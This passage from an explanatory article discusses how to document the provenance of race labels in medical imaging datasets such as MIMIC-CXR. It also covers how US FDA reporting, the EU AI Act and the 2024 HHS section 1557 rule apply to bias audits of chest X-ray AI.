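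Auditors can directly measure only the causes that they have thought of and that someone has recorded. More than half of the detection gap remained after Lotter's correction, and auditors could not have found this without race labels. Direct measurements are therefore better for finding a remedy than for deciding whether a group is being harmed.

### Reporting where the labels came from

Tsalidis and colleagues want developers to include a short notice stating how the race data behind their models were collected. In the version they prefer, the developer names the source and describes the method, such as an online form that patients filled in before their appointment. In the other, the developer says they do not know the method and "cannot warranty the quality" of the data. Developers who combine several datasets should describe each one and disclose whether any missing labels were filled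 in by guesswork.

Tsalidis and colleagues expect many developers to use the second version at first. They hope buyers will come to prefer better-documented models, but offer no evidence of this yet. Admitting ignorance would discourage readers from treating "self-reported" as fact when nobody has checked, though it doesn't make an audit more accurate.

A dataset card, a short standard document published with a dataset, would be a natural place for this information. For the race labels in MIMIC-CXR, an honest entry might read:

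| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where did the label come from? | The hospital record, matched by patient number |
| Who chose it? | The patient, a relative or a clerk; not recorded |
| When? | At each admission, sometimes years before or after the X-ray |
| What if the labels conflict? | Each user decides; one study took the most frequent label |
| How often does it match the patient's own answer? | Unknown |

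The last row matters most for an audit. A hospital could use an error rate from a sample of its own patients to report a range for the true gap as well as the measured one. But finding that error rate requires interviews, and a wide range could give a developer an excuse to do nothing. The auditor can guard against that by deciding, before seeing the results, how large a possible gap would justify further investigation.

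### What the rules require

Ruffle and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found no demographic reporting on test patients for 95.5% of them. The European Union's AI Act formally goes further by setting quality criteria for the data in high-risk systems, covering how the data were collected and where they came from. A notice like the one Tsalidis and colleagues propose could help developers meet those criteria.

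A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services applied section 1557, the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, to "patient care decision support tools", including AI that helps with clinical decisions. The rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

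Because a chest radiograph model's only input is usually an image, a hospital could argue that it doesn't have to list the model, even though software can predict race from the same image. The 2024 rule's general ban covers discrimination through any such tool, whatever its inputs. But the duty to look for problems in advance applies more clearly to a lung function formula that uses the patient's sex than to an X-ray model that misses more disease in women.
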